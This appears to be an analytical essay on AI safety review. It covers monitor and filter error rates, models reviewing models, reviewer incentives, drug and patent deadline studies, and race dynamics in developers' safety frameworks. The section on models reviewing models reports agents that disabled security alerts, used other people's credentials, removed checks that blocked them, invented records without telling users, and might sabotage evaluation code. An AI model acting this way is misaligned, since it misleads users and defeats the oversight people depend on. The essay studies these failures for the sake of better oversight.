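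Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, fewer than 1% of alerts are real, because harmless records outnumber serious ones by about 100,000 to one. If there are about 1,000 alerts a day and one person can check 50, the company needs about 20 people, each of whom will see a real alert roughly once every two days.

Suppose the company then adds a filter that rereads every alert and keeps 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. On average, this leaves 8.55 true alerts and 50 false ones a day, or about 59. Checking them now takes little more than one person, and about one alert in seven is real. However, the share of serious records the company catches falls from 90% to 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95).

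This would be a good trade for most companies. The 20 reviewers would probably miss some true alerts anyway after days of reading false ones, and the company may never have hired all 20. Without the filter, 10 reviewers would leave half of the alerts unread each day.

The calculation assumes that every record reaches the monitor. If 10% never do, as may have happened with OpenAI's Codex traffic, the company catches only about 77% of the serious records. Testing the monitor and the filter would not reveal the loss, because both would be as accurate as before.

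It also assumes that the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the monitor's. If both run on similar models, they may wrongly flag the same harmless records. If the filter kept half of the false alarms instead of 5%, the company would need about 10 people again.

| Arrangement | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 9 | 1,000 | About 20 |
| Monitor and filter, unrelated mistakes | 8.55 | 50 | Slightly more than 1 |
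| Monitor and filter, fooled by the same harmless records | 8.55 | 500 | About 10 |

Shared blind spots cause more harm when the company tries to find out what it is missing. The filter rereads only alerts, so it cannot catch the one serious record a day that the monitor fails to flag. To estimate how many serious records the monitor misses, the company could have the filter reread everything the monitor cleared over 100 days. In that time the monitor would have caught 900 serious records and missed 100.

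If the filter and the monitor have different blind spots, the filter will find about 95 of the records the monitor missed, and the company will correctly conclude that its monitor catches about 90% of serious records. If they share blind spots, the filter might find only 10. The company would then believe that its monitor had caught 900 of 910 serious records, or almost 99%, and managers would have little reason to pay for more reviewers.

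This is a reason to use layers that work from different evidence. OpenAI's probes measure a model's internal activity and its reviewer model reads text, so they are less likely to make the same mistakes than two reviewer models would be. Network logs differ even more from both. They can show that an agent contacted an outside computer even if nothing in its reasoning looked suspicious.

Developers can also test their monitors by planting cases whose answers they already know. OpenAI and Anthropic both test their offline monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that staff have constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. But GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders cannot judge how well the whole system works from the results published so far. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the synthetic attacks,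 but not how many of them pass the later filters and reach a person.

In the invented example, this would mean publishing the 90% and leaving out the 85.5%, a small difference. The difference could be much larger at Anthropic, where only about 50 of the 100,000 transcripts flagged each week reach a person. If the automated review between flagging and human review discarded half of the synthetic attacks, the published figure would not change.

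### Models that review models

People cannot read most of what agents produce, so developers use models to do it. AINews reports that OpenAI has built a monitor on GPT-5.4 and now also uses models as investigators. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the same limit in code review, where the speed at which people can review code has become the constraint as Claude writes more of it.

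A case at Anthropic shows how useful these reviewers can be. For eleven months from May 2025, an internal setting switched off the filters that should have blocked exchanges about biological weapons on platforms used by outside contractors. It also stopped the filters from recording alerts. About 133 million exchanges passed through. Checking them by hand at 50 a day would have taken about 2.7 million working days.

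Anthropic instead had a model, Claude Sonnet 5, reread all the exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the model flagged 1,197 of them. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly worrying misuse, although a handful of conversations could have served either harmless or harmful purposes.

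This manual check could show that flagged exchanges were harmless, but not whether Sonnet 5 had missed harmful ones among the other 133 million. Anthropic still concluded that other undiscovered problems of this kind were now more likely to exist, and it raised its estimate of the risk from chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low but not negligible".

Developers also use models to look for problems before they occur in normal work. OpenAI gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to search for situations where another model misbehaves. The auditors can change the task, watch the response and try again. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, and invented records to replace lost data without telling the user. OpenAI turns confirmed findings into fixed tests for later models. It has also used models to read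 users' reactions to answers, since frustration can reveal a mistake that the user has not identified.

Diario TI reports that Anthropic's offline monitors are weaker than the models they watch. A weaker monitor is cheaper to run and, if it were itself misaligned, would probably be less able to hide it, but it may not understand what a stronger model is doing. An equally capable monitor would understand more, but it might share the model's faults if both came from the same training.

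Reviewers face a further difficulty when the model under review has helped build their tools. Anthropic's staff relied heavily on Claude Opus 4.6 for coding, analysis and technical research. In assessing whether the model might sabotage that work, the company considered deliberately poor safety research, manipulated experiments and tampering with later models' training data. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* reports that Anthropic found no sign of consistent hidden goals but could not rule out rare failures in particular circumstances. If such a failure affected the code that runs an evaluation, the scores might look normal, and staff short of time before a launch would have little reason to inspect the code.

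A model can interfere with its own supervision even if it has no hidden goals. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts. Staff can make such mistakes less dangerous by giving agents no control over the alerts.

Anthropic has also tried using a model to review its own claims. Before publishing its August risk report, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 the section on misaligned models, along with confidential documents, source code and many internal Slack channels. In a review produced in 24 minutes, the model described the section as an honest and broadly accurate account of what Anthropic believed. But it criticised one passage as more reassuring than the facts supported, because a mechanism for excluding certain data from training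 had failed several times.

Staff could check that criticism against the company's records, whether or not they trusted the model. The favourable overall verdict is harder to check, and it came from a model Anthropic had trained. The section was partly about whether that model could be trusted.

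## Why does pressure for output weaken review?

A company can count the reviews its staff finish in a week, but not the faults they miss. If it rewards people for what it can count, they have a reason to finish more reviews and check each one less carefully. Reviewers who resist this still have only the time their managers give them, and the managers are under the same pressure.

Economists developed the theory decades ago for ordinary jobs. The evidence comes mostly from drug regulators and patent offices, whose decisions leave a longer public record than those of AI developers. Some of this evidence is disputed.

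### Paying for what is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how an employer should pay someone whose job has several parts. In one example, a production worker is supposed to make many goods and make them well. If the employer pays per item and cannot easily check quality, the worker may produce more items of lower quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom also discuss proposals to pay teachers based on their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity and creative thinking. In 1989, a South Carolina teacher gave her classes answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

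The theory treats attention as limited. Suppose a reviewer divides each week between closing reviews and searching for faults that are hard to find. The employer has a measure of each, x1 and x2, and pays

wage = b + (a1 × x1) + (a2 × x2)

where b is a fixed salary and a1 and a2 are the bonuses for each unit of measured performance. In the main version of the theory, an hour of work costs the reviewer the same effort whichever task it goes to. The reviewer therefore earns most by spending each hour on the task with the better bonus. If a1 is positive and a2 is zero, that task is always closing reviews.

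Raising a2, the bonus for finding faults, is costly for the employer because fault-finding is measured poorly. A reviewer who reports nothing in a month may have been careless or may have examined a model with no faults. A bonus based on this measure makes pay depend largely on luck, and an employee who dislikes risk will want compensation for that. In the theory, this compensation rises with the random error in the measure and with the square of the bonus. When the error is very large, the best bonus for finding faults is close to zero.

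Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that the harder one task is to measure, the smaller the bonus should be for any task that competes with it for attention. A fixed salary can be the best contract even if the employer can measure output well and employees would respond strongly to a bonus. A reviewer on a fixed salary will usually still do some work, and has no financial reason to neglect the part that nobody can measure.

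Pay and hiring in other industries fit this reasoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that people who own a franchised store face strong financial incentives, while managers of identical company-owned stores receive no incentive pay. Electronics firms tend to employ their own sales staff, rather than independent representatives, when parts of the job are hard to measure. These patterns support the multitask theory but don't prove it, because other theories could also explain them.

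An employer can also divide the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that it should put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, and give stronger incentives only to the person in the first. An AI developer could then reward its product teams for launches and pay its reviewers a plain salary. This is another reason to separate builders from overseers, as the three lines model does. Rules can also replace bonuses. If a product manager cannot launch anything without a reviewer's approval, the company does not need to measure how careful the manager is.

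Both remedies still leave one executive responsible for both revenue and safety. That executive sets the launch date, and everyone can see whether a launch was on time. If the company rewards the executive for launches, the executive has a reason to schedule short reviews, even if the reviewers aren't paid per review. Even conscientious reviewers may then run out of time.

OpenAI's September training guidelines address this by making managers answer for a run's safety case in their performance reviews. This gives managers some incentive to do the neglected task. But completeness and timeliness are the easiest things to check in a performance review, and a manager could do well on both with a safety case that makes a weak argument.

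### How long should a review last?

An invented example shows how deadlines affect how many faults reviewers miss. A company must decide in advance how many days to spend reviewing a new AI model. There is a 10% chance that the model has a serious fault (p = 0.1). If it does, the reviewers find the fault at a rate of 5% a day (r = 0.05) and fix it at no cost. A missed fault costs 1,000 units (L = 1,000), and each day of delay costs 1 unit (c = 1).

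The chance that reviewers have still not found an existing fault after t days is exp(−rt). This is 61% after 10 days, 37% after 20 and 22% after 30. Each extra day is therefore less useful than the one before. The company's total expected cost is the cost of the delay plus the expected cost of a missed fault:

ct + pL exp(−rt)

One more day of review adds c to the first part and takes r × p × L × exp(−rt) off the second. The company should stop when the two are equal:

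r p L exp(−rt) = c

On the first day, review prevents about 5 units of expected harm and costs 1. The daily benefit falls to 1 unit after about 32 days, so the company should stop then. By that point, reviewers will have missed 20% of the faults. Since one AI model in ten has a fault before review, about 2% of models are released with one.

If each day of delay costs twice as much, the best review lasts only about 18 days and misses 40% of faults. This happens even though everyone in the company is as careful and honest as before, the reviewers are just as skilled, and the executive still weighs costs correctly.

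The result is worse if most of the harm falls on other people. Suppose the company bears only a fifth of it, so a missed fault costs the company 200 units. The first day of review costs the company 1 unit and prevents 1 unit of expected harm to it, and each later day prevents less, so the company does not review at all. Skipping a 32-day review saves the company about 16 units but raises the expected cost to everyone, including the company, from about 52 units to 100.

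| Situation | Best length of review for the company | Share of faults missed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 32 days | 20% |
| Each day of delay costs twice as much | 18 days | 40% |
| Company bears half of the harm | 18 days | 40% |
| Company bears a fifth of the harm | No review | 100% |
| Reviewers find faults twice as fast | 23 days | 10% |
| A missed fault costs the company twice the harm it causes | 46 days | 10% |

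A shorter review is sometimes the right choice. A delay can hurt people who need a useful product as well as the company selling it. When the higher loss from delay falls on society too, 18 days of review are better for everyone than 32. But if the company loses money only because customers would go to a competitor, those customers still get a product, and the company loses far more than society does. Economists study this case with models of races between firms.

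Pressure to release more models can also shorten reviews without anyone deciding to shorten them. If the company doubles its releases but keeps the same reviewers, each AI model gets about 16 days of review instead of 32. The reviewers then miss about 45% of faults instead of 20%, on twice as many releases, so about four and a half times as many faults reach users.

Among other simplifications, the example assumes that reviewers would eventually find every fault. Suppose instead that a quarter of faults would escape their tests, however long the tests ran. The company should then stop after about 26 days, because further review is less likely to find anything, and it will miss 45% of faults. Poor tests therefore make a long review less attractive as well as less effective. If the company does not know that its tests are poor, it will stop after 32 days and believe that it has missed only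 20%.

The example also assumes that the chance of a fault is fixed, but the deadline that shortens the review may have rushed the builders too. If rushing doubles the chance of a fault to 20%, the best length for the review rises to about 46 days, even though the company is under pressure to shorten it.

Nobody at a real developer knows these numbers in advance. An executive who wants to keep a launch date can assume a low probability of a fault, and the reviewers may have no figure of their own to challenge it with. Averages are also a poor guide to harm on the scale that safety frameworks cover. A company can absorb small losses over hundreds of releases, but releasing its next hundred models safely would not make up for thousands of deaths. Finally, the example holds only if the company acts on what the reviewers find, which depends on their authority.

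### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Drug regulation is one of the few fields in which researchers can compare the timing of a review with what happened afterwards. Until 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadlines for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. Congress then passed a law under which drug companies paid fees for extra staff and the FDA accepted deadlines. The FDA had six months to review priority drugs, which improve substantially on existing treatments, and twelve months to review others. Congress shortened the twelve-month deadline to ten months in 1997. The agency had to meet the deadline for nine drugs in ten or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

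In 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the FDA approved more drugs just before its review deadlines, and that those drugs were more likely to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the finding in a letter to the journal the same year.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of 1,034 drug approvals over a longer period, from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month deadline, the approval rate for priority drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month it had fallen nearly twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, there was no such peak in the sixth month.

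They also compared drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, using approvals from 1993 to 2007. The odds that a drug would later need a new boxed warning, a prominent safety warning on its label, were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. Their odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high, though withdrawals are rare and this figure probably depends on few drugs. The comparison adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's priority status, the manufacturer's experience and the number of earlier drugs for the same disease.

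Carpenter and colleagues suggest that the damage happens late in the review, when staff should be deciding what warnings to put on the label and planning how to manage the drug's risks. The FDA may therefore be right to approve a drug but set the wrong conditions for its use. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it released a model that was acceptable in principle with safeguards that nobody had tested properly.

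Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so their reviews are more likely to be unfinished when the deadline approaches. These drugs might have had more safety problems even if the FDA had taken another six months. The researchers tried to adjust for difficulty, but they could do so only for the kinds that appeared in their data.

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reject the result altogether. They say the analysis left out obvious differences between drugs and that the data contained several clear errors. After correcting both, they found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli, who had also signed the FDA officials' 2008 letter, probably know the agency's records better than outsiders do, but they have a reason to defend its decisions.

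Later studies also disagree. Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. According to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, new safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among those approved near a deadline, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. Carpenter and colleagues reported a larger difference in the same direction. But in a 2017 study of new drugs in the agency's internal database, FDA staff found that approval close to the deadline did not predict later boxed warnings or safety withdrawals, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

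Downing and colleagues also found fewer safety events among drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. A short review is therefore not necessarily a bad one. Reviewers who finish early may have done so because the evidence was clear, whereas those who finish at the deadline may have run out of time. A developer that tracks only the average length of its reviews could not distinguish between these two cases.

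### Deadlines that nobody set

Regulators hurry even when no rule requires it, so their behavior is relevant to companies where reviewers are only expected to finish on time and don't face a financial penalty like the one attached to the FDA's formal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, studied more than 8,000 approvals in the United States, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. Almost 19% of them came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

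As far as Cohen and colleagues knew, no regulator in the study had a formal target for December. The FDA reports its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so an annual quota would have produced a rush then. The researchers think the staff wanted to finish pending work before a natural break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects in both the United States and the European Union than comparable drugs approved at other times. The increase was larger in years when regulators left more of their approvals until December. The European estimate was stronger than the American one, which was only weakly significant.

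The researchers also found that drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and that companies did not seem to time their applications to reach the regulator in a busy month. Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure of safety because widely used drugs produce more of them, but the American result held after the researchers adjusted for how widely people used each drug. Even so, the study shows only a correlation between December approvals and adverse effects, which the researchers attribute to rushed review.

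Cohen and colleagues argue that a hurried regulator finds approving a drug more attractive than rejecting it, because the public can see an approved drug immediately, while its harm may take years to appear. In Downing's study, half of the drugs that had a safety event went more than 4.2 years before the first one. When a regulator rejects a drug, the manufacturer complains immediately, and the regulator can never identify the patients it saved. An AI reviewer who delays a launch is in a similar position, since nobody will observe the harm that the unreleased version would have caused.

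Cohen and colleagues do not conclude that faster approval is bad overall. If regulators are usually too cautious, a little haste might help more patients than it harms. But they doubt that relaxing standards only in December is the best policy. They suggest limiting how many drugs a regulator may approve in one month, or giving drugs approved during a rush a second review before they go on sale. An AI developer could copy the second idea by having a fresh reviewer check any approval given in the last few days before a launch.

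### Patent examiners with less time

The drug studies are all limited because the reviews that run up to a deadline may be the hard ones. Research on patent examiners partly avoids this problem. The US patent office allots examiners time for each application, and less of it as they are promoted. In a 2017 article, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions to compare how the same person worked with more time and with less.

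After a promotion, patent examiners were more hurried. They scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of below-average quality. To reject an application, an examiner has to find a reason, usually an earlier invention that is too similar, and that takes time.

A promotion changes more than an examiner's time allowance. Senior examiners have more experience and may need less time, which is why the patent office gives them less. They may also face less supervision. But experience should improve their decisions, so it cannot easily explain why the additional patents were worse. The study is therefore better evidence that time itself matters than the drug research is.

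Patent examiners work for the government and handle many similar applications, whereas an AI developer's safety team may review only a few very different models a year. But approval can be the default in both settings. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a release can go ahead by default if the first tests find nothing. When the automated scores stay low, the Safety Advisory Group needs a reason to ask for a deeper investigation, and its members need time to find that reason.

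### Evidence from technology companies

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali and colleagues, 2023) reports on interviews with people responsible for putting AI ethics into practice at technology companies. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethical problems in companies that organised their work around product launches. The companies also set numerical goals, and ethics was hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that the staff relied on. People who raised concerns took a personal risk.

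The second complaint closely matches what Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts. But interviews record how the work felt to the people doing it, and cannot show how many products had faults that a stronger ethics team would have caught. The study also predates most of the safety frameworks now in force, and people who worked on ethics in 2023 often had no formal role in release decisions. The study is useful mainly as a description of how launch targets displace other work.

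A more recent study (He et al., July 2026) of 802 software developers under a mandate to double their output suggests otherwise. Output doubled, while the share of proposed changes good enough to merge into the shared code stayed flat, as did the share that developers later reverted, or took out again.

This result contradicts a simple reading of the multitask theory. The mandate rewarded quantity, which is easy to count, so quality should have suffered. If reviewers had twice as many changes to check in the same hours, they should have missed more faults, and some of those faults should have led to reverts. The study suggests that pressure for output does not always lower quality, at least where people can raise their productivity by other means. Any general claim that faster work means worse review has to explain this result.

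But revert rates are a narrow measure of quality. Developers revert a change when somebody notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that removing the change is easier than repairing it. The figures leave out security weaknesses that no attacker has used yet and faults that developers fix with another change. Suppose developers revert 20 of every 1,000 changes, and 5 more contain a fault that nobody notices for two years. If those 5 rose to 20, the revert rate would still be 2%.

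A flat merge rate is even harder to interpret. It could mean that the quality of the changes and the strictness of review both stayed the same, or that the changes got worse and reviewers became more lenient, especially if the reviewers had output targets of their own.

Even if the share of changes that are faulty stays constant, doubling the number of changes doubles the number of faulty ones that reach the shared code. That may be acceptable for ordinary software, where the amount of useful work also doubles and a revert can undo the damage in minutes. It is less acceptable for the release of an AI model with a dangerous capability, because withdrawing the model does not undo what users have already done with it.

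### When faster review can stay good

In the invented example above, a company has several reasons to review well under pressure, including its reputation. If customers leave after a public failure, the company's loss from a missed fault may be greater than the harm to others. If the loss is twice that harm, the best review lasts 46 days, two weeks longer than in the starting case. A company in this position might be too cautious, as the FDA's critics said the agency was before 1992.

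Reputation works best as a check when people learn about a failure quickly and know whom to blame. OpenAI's pause came after the Hugging Face break-in, which another company had disclosed within days. Carpenter and colleagues describe the opposite situation at regulators, where anyone can see a missed deadline but the damage a bad decision does to their reputation is uncertain and develops slowly, if at all. If a fault takes four years to appear, the manager who shortened the review may have a different job by then.

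Liability can help even when customers do not react, because it makes the company pay for harm to other people. In the example, a company that bears a fifth of the harm does no review, and one that bears half of it reviews for 18 days. A modest change in the law could have a large effect on a company near the point where review stops being worthwhile. But the victims have to find out what harmed them and prove it, and the company has to be able to pay, which it cannot do in full if a catastrophe has bankrupted it.

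If automated tools let reviewers find faults twice as fast, the best review takes 23 days instead of 32 and misses 10% of faults instead of 20%. Even a company that bears only a fifth of the harm would then review for about 7 days, but it would still miss half of the faults. Such tools are the strongest reason to think developers can release models more often without weakening review.

Whether they do depends on how managers use the time saved. If managers cut the review from 32 days to 16, it will catch as many faults as before, but if they cut it to 8, it will miss about 45%, which is more than it missed with the old tools. The calculation also assumes that the tools find every kind of fault faster. If they speed up only the routine tests, the review will look more productive, but unusual faults will take as long to find as before.

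Developers could also address the problem that Holmstrom and Milgrom started from, which is that nobody can measure careful review. OpenAI and Anthropic already test their monitors with synthetic attacks. A developer could test its human reviewers the same way, by planting known faults in some of the material they check and recording how many they find and how that number changes as a launch approaches. Managers would then have a measure of quality as well as a count of reviews closed. They would need to keep changing the planted faults, or reviewers would learn to look for those and neglect the rest, just as teachers may teach only what is on the test.

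## What does competition do to the rules reviewers apply?

When one AI developer delays a release for review, customers may go to a rival that did not. If every developer delayed by the same month, none would fall behind. How much business a company loses by reviewing carefully therefore depends partly on how careful its competitors are. A company that fears falling behind can loosen its written rules, or it can keep the wording and accept weaker evidence that a model meets them. Outsiders can spot a rewritten rule by comparing two versions of a policy, but they may never learn that reviewers accepted weaker evidence.

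### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions can only lower it, and the team with the highest score wins.

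The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect the risk. A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

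The value of µ determines how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is large, the most capable team usually wins whatever its rivals do, so a team gains little by cutting precautions.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With n teams, each one sets its safety at

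s = µ / (e × n)

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at a safety level of 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins are now slightly more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut. Its rival reasons the same way. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain from another cut equals the loss and the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

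Each team wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed completely safe, but its expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

The risk of disaster rises with more rivals. With five teams, each wins a fifth of the time, so cutting safety by 0.01 lowers a team's expected payoff by only 0.002, while raising its chance of winning by as much as it did with fewer teams. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, which leaves an 80% risk of disaster.

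The table gives the risk of disaster when µ = 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for different levels of knowledge.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because teams can tell when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak takes fewer precautions because it has little chance of winning safely. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader sets its safety level at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. The race is therefore most dangerous when it is close. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 0.05 ahead chooses 0.05.

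More rivals can lower the risk of disaster. If each team knows only its own capability, with µ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. In this case only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

These percentages are not forecasts. Armstrong and colleagues assume a single race with one winner, but real developers release many models and can recover from losing a month. That probably makes losing less serious, which means a lower e. They also assume that precautions never help a team compete, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes.

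### When caution helps a company compete

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom but argues that a "race to the top" can counteract it. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

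A small change to the race model shows how much this could matter. Let a team's score be c − ks, where k is the share of the penalty for caution that remains after the company has won recruits and customers by being careful. The equilibrium becomes s = µ / (k × e × n). With five teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, halving the penalty doubles safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If there is no penalty overall, every team chooses complete safety.

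Nobody has measured k for a real developer. Amodei's evidence is his own account of how other companies reacted after recruits turned them down for Anthropic. The effect is probably stronger for practices recruits can see, such as publishing a risk report, than for how strictly a reviewer reads one.

Amodei also acknowledges that a company can do more to improve its rivals' practices when it leads, but that leading speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race on both practices and speed, and he considers even the practices at the "top" badly inadequate.

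### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers what the company may do if another developer releases, or merely develops, a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" for that kind of capability.

OpenAI sets conditions on the change. It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

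OpenAI defends the clause by pointing out that a rival's release raises the overall risk whatever OpenAI does, which limits how much harm OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a competitor's unguarded model, OpenAI's model will stop few attackers by refusing the same request, but it may still turn away people trying to defend their systems. OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

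That condition still lets the least careful developer determine how far the others can lower their safeguards. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 100, with OpenAI at 90 and a rival at 40, OpenAI could drop to 41 and remain more protective than the rival. Two other careful companies with the same clause could then do the same, and all three would end up just above the rival.

Only the condition on overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition. Three companies could each conclude truthfully that their own change made little difference, even though the changes together made a significant difference. A second poorly guarded model gives attackers somewhere to go when the first company bans their accounts, and it may be better at some tasks than the first.

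OpenAI would also struggle to confirm what a rival has done. Its staff can test whether a competitor's public model refuses dangerous requests, but they cannot see how the competitor monitors its users or whom it bans. OpenAI wrote in its statement of 30 November 2026 that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies followed comparable standards. If its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) took "rigorously confirm" literally, it might therefore rarely recommend using the clause, but the clause would be much easier to use if the group accepted press reports and a few tests as confirmation.

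The clause is probably still in force, since OpenAI does not appear to have published its rewritten framework by the end of November.

The SAG can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When the SAG decides whether safeguards are sufficient, OpenAI tells it to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and any public evidence of their safeguards. The clause's conditions don't apply to this step. The group could find safeguards insufficient in March and find the same safeguards sufficient in June because a competitor had released a similar model in April. OpenAI would not have to announce a change, because its written requirements would be the same.

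This might be a reasonable judgement, because the group is supposed to count baseline risk under the framework. It might also be an excuse to approve a model that the company wants to ship. An outsider would need the SAG's unpublished reasoning to tell which. A reviewer inside the company could make the difference easier to see by recording separately whether the safeguards would be sufficient if no rival had released anything and whether they are sufficient now.

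### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that one company stopping alone can increase the risk of disaster. In the race model, if a team that would have won with a safety level of 0.5 drops out and a team with a level of 0.2 wins instead, the risk rises from 50% to 80%. Keeping a promise to stop in those circumstances would make everyone less safe. The promise may also have little effect if the company would break it under pressure.

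In November, Amodei gave related reasons against stopping or pausing AI development in general. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Every team can believe it is the careful one and that its rivals would do worse. If five developers all reason this way, none pauses, even if they would all prefer that everyone did. The new condition, under which a company pauses only when it is well ahead, also resembles the equilibrium in the race model when everyone knows everyone's capability. In that equilibrium, the leader takes precautions in proportion to its lead. Such a company will pause when it has the least to lose by pausing, and keep going in a close race, when the model predicts the most danger.

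Under the old pledge, a reviewer who wanted a pause had to show that the safeguards were inadequate. Since the change, they may also have to show that Anthropic has a significant lead. Test results cannot establish that, and the executives who follow competitors' products and revenue are likely to know more about it than the safety staff. An executive could accept everything a reviewer says about the model and still decide against a pause because the company's lead is too small.

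A looser written rule does not always lead to looser practice. Anthropic later postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January without citing any rule that required it. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei described this and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. An experiment lasts only as long as managers support it, so it gives reviewers a weaker argument than a commitment would when a manager disagrees with them.

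### Why a shared rule needs enforcement

In the example with two teams, each team would double its expected payoff, from 0.25 to 0.5, if both agreed to be completely safe. A shared rule could therefore leave every developer better off, because it removes the penalty for being the only careful one.

The agreement would not hold by itself. If one team keeps to complete safety, the other does best by quietly cutting its own safety level to about 0.82. This raises its chance of winning from 50% to 67% and its expected payoff from 0.5 to about 0.54. The honest team's payoff falls to 0.33, so it would soon break the agreement too.

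Cheating gains a developer only about 0.04, however, so a modest penalty could deter it. If inspectors catch a quarter of cheats, a penalty of 0.18 is enough. If they catch only one in twenty, the penalty would need to be almost 0.9, nearly the value of winning the race. Penalties that severe are hard to impose on a large company, so deterrence depends heavily on how well outsiders can check what developers do.

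Competition law can make even an agreement without inspectors difficult. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter developers from testing safety jointly and from sharing information and resources, even when this would clearly be beneficial. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to release products more slowly, because the delay would harm customers and the companies could describe an ordinary cartel as a safety measure.

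### The staff letter and Amodei's first essay

On 28 July 2026, staff at leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 of them had signed it. They asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. This is narrower than a call to slow down immediately, and people who disagreed about the present danger could all sign it.

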